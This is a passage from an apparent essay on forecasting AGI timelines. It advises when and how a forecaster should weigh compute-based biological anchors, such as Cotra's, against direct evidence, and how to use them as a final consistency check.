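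This is the better position, because plans depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Yudkowsky's fear that stating a probability would mislead him is a reason to use the number carefully. He could calculate it, compare it with his intuition, and wait to act on it until he understood why they differed.

### An order of work

A forecaster can get most of the benefit of an anchor, such as a computing-power estimate, and avoid much of the harm by waiting to look at it. She should first write down her probabilities based on her most direct evidence, along with what would change her mind. Then, before she knows the anchor's value, she can estimate how much weight it deserves from the size of its likely error.

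She should do the full calculation on paper if the weight is well above a fifth, or if she expects growth in compute to stop at a level where AGI might or might not be possible. In the second case, a small change in the requirement could decide whether AGI ever arrives. Anyone publishing a forecast that others will rely on has another reason to show the calculation, because readers can then correct it. If the weight is well below a fifth and no decision depends on very late dates, she can leave the anchor out without losing much.

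In intermediate cases, the anchor is most useful as a final check. A forecaster can work out how much compute her finished forecast implies AGI needs, and compare that with the biological figures. For example, somebody who gives AGI a 90% chance by late 2028 is probably almost as confident that about 10^31 effective FLOP will be enough, because at the measured growth rate developers will have little more than that by then. That is roughly the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, so about half of even that anchor's distribution lies higher. Conversely, somebody who gives AGI only a 5% chance by 2040 must expect growth to slow or something other than compute to be missing, because at the same growth rate developers would by then have passed Cotra's median for the whole of evolution.

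Neither forecaster has to change her probabilities just because the comparison shows a mismatch. Each should look for a good reason for the mismatch and revise her forecast only if she cannot find one.
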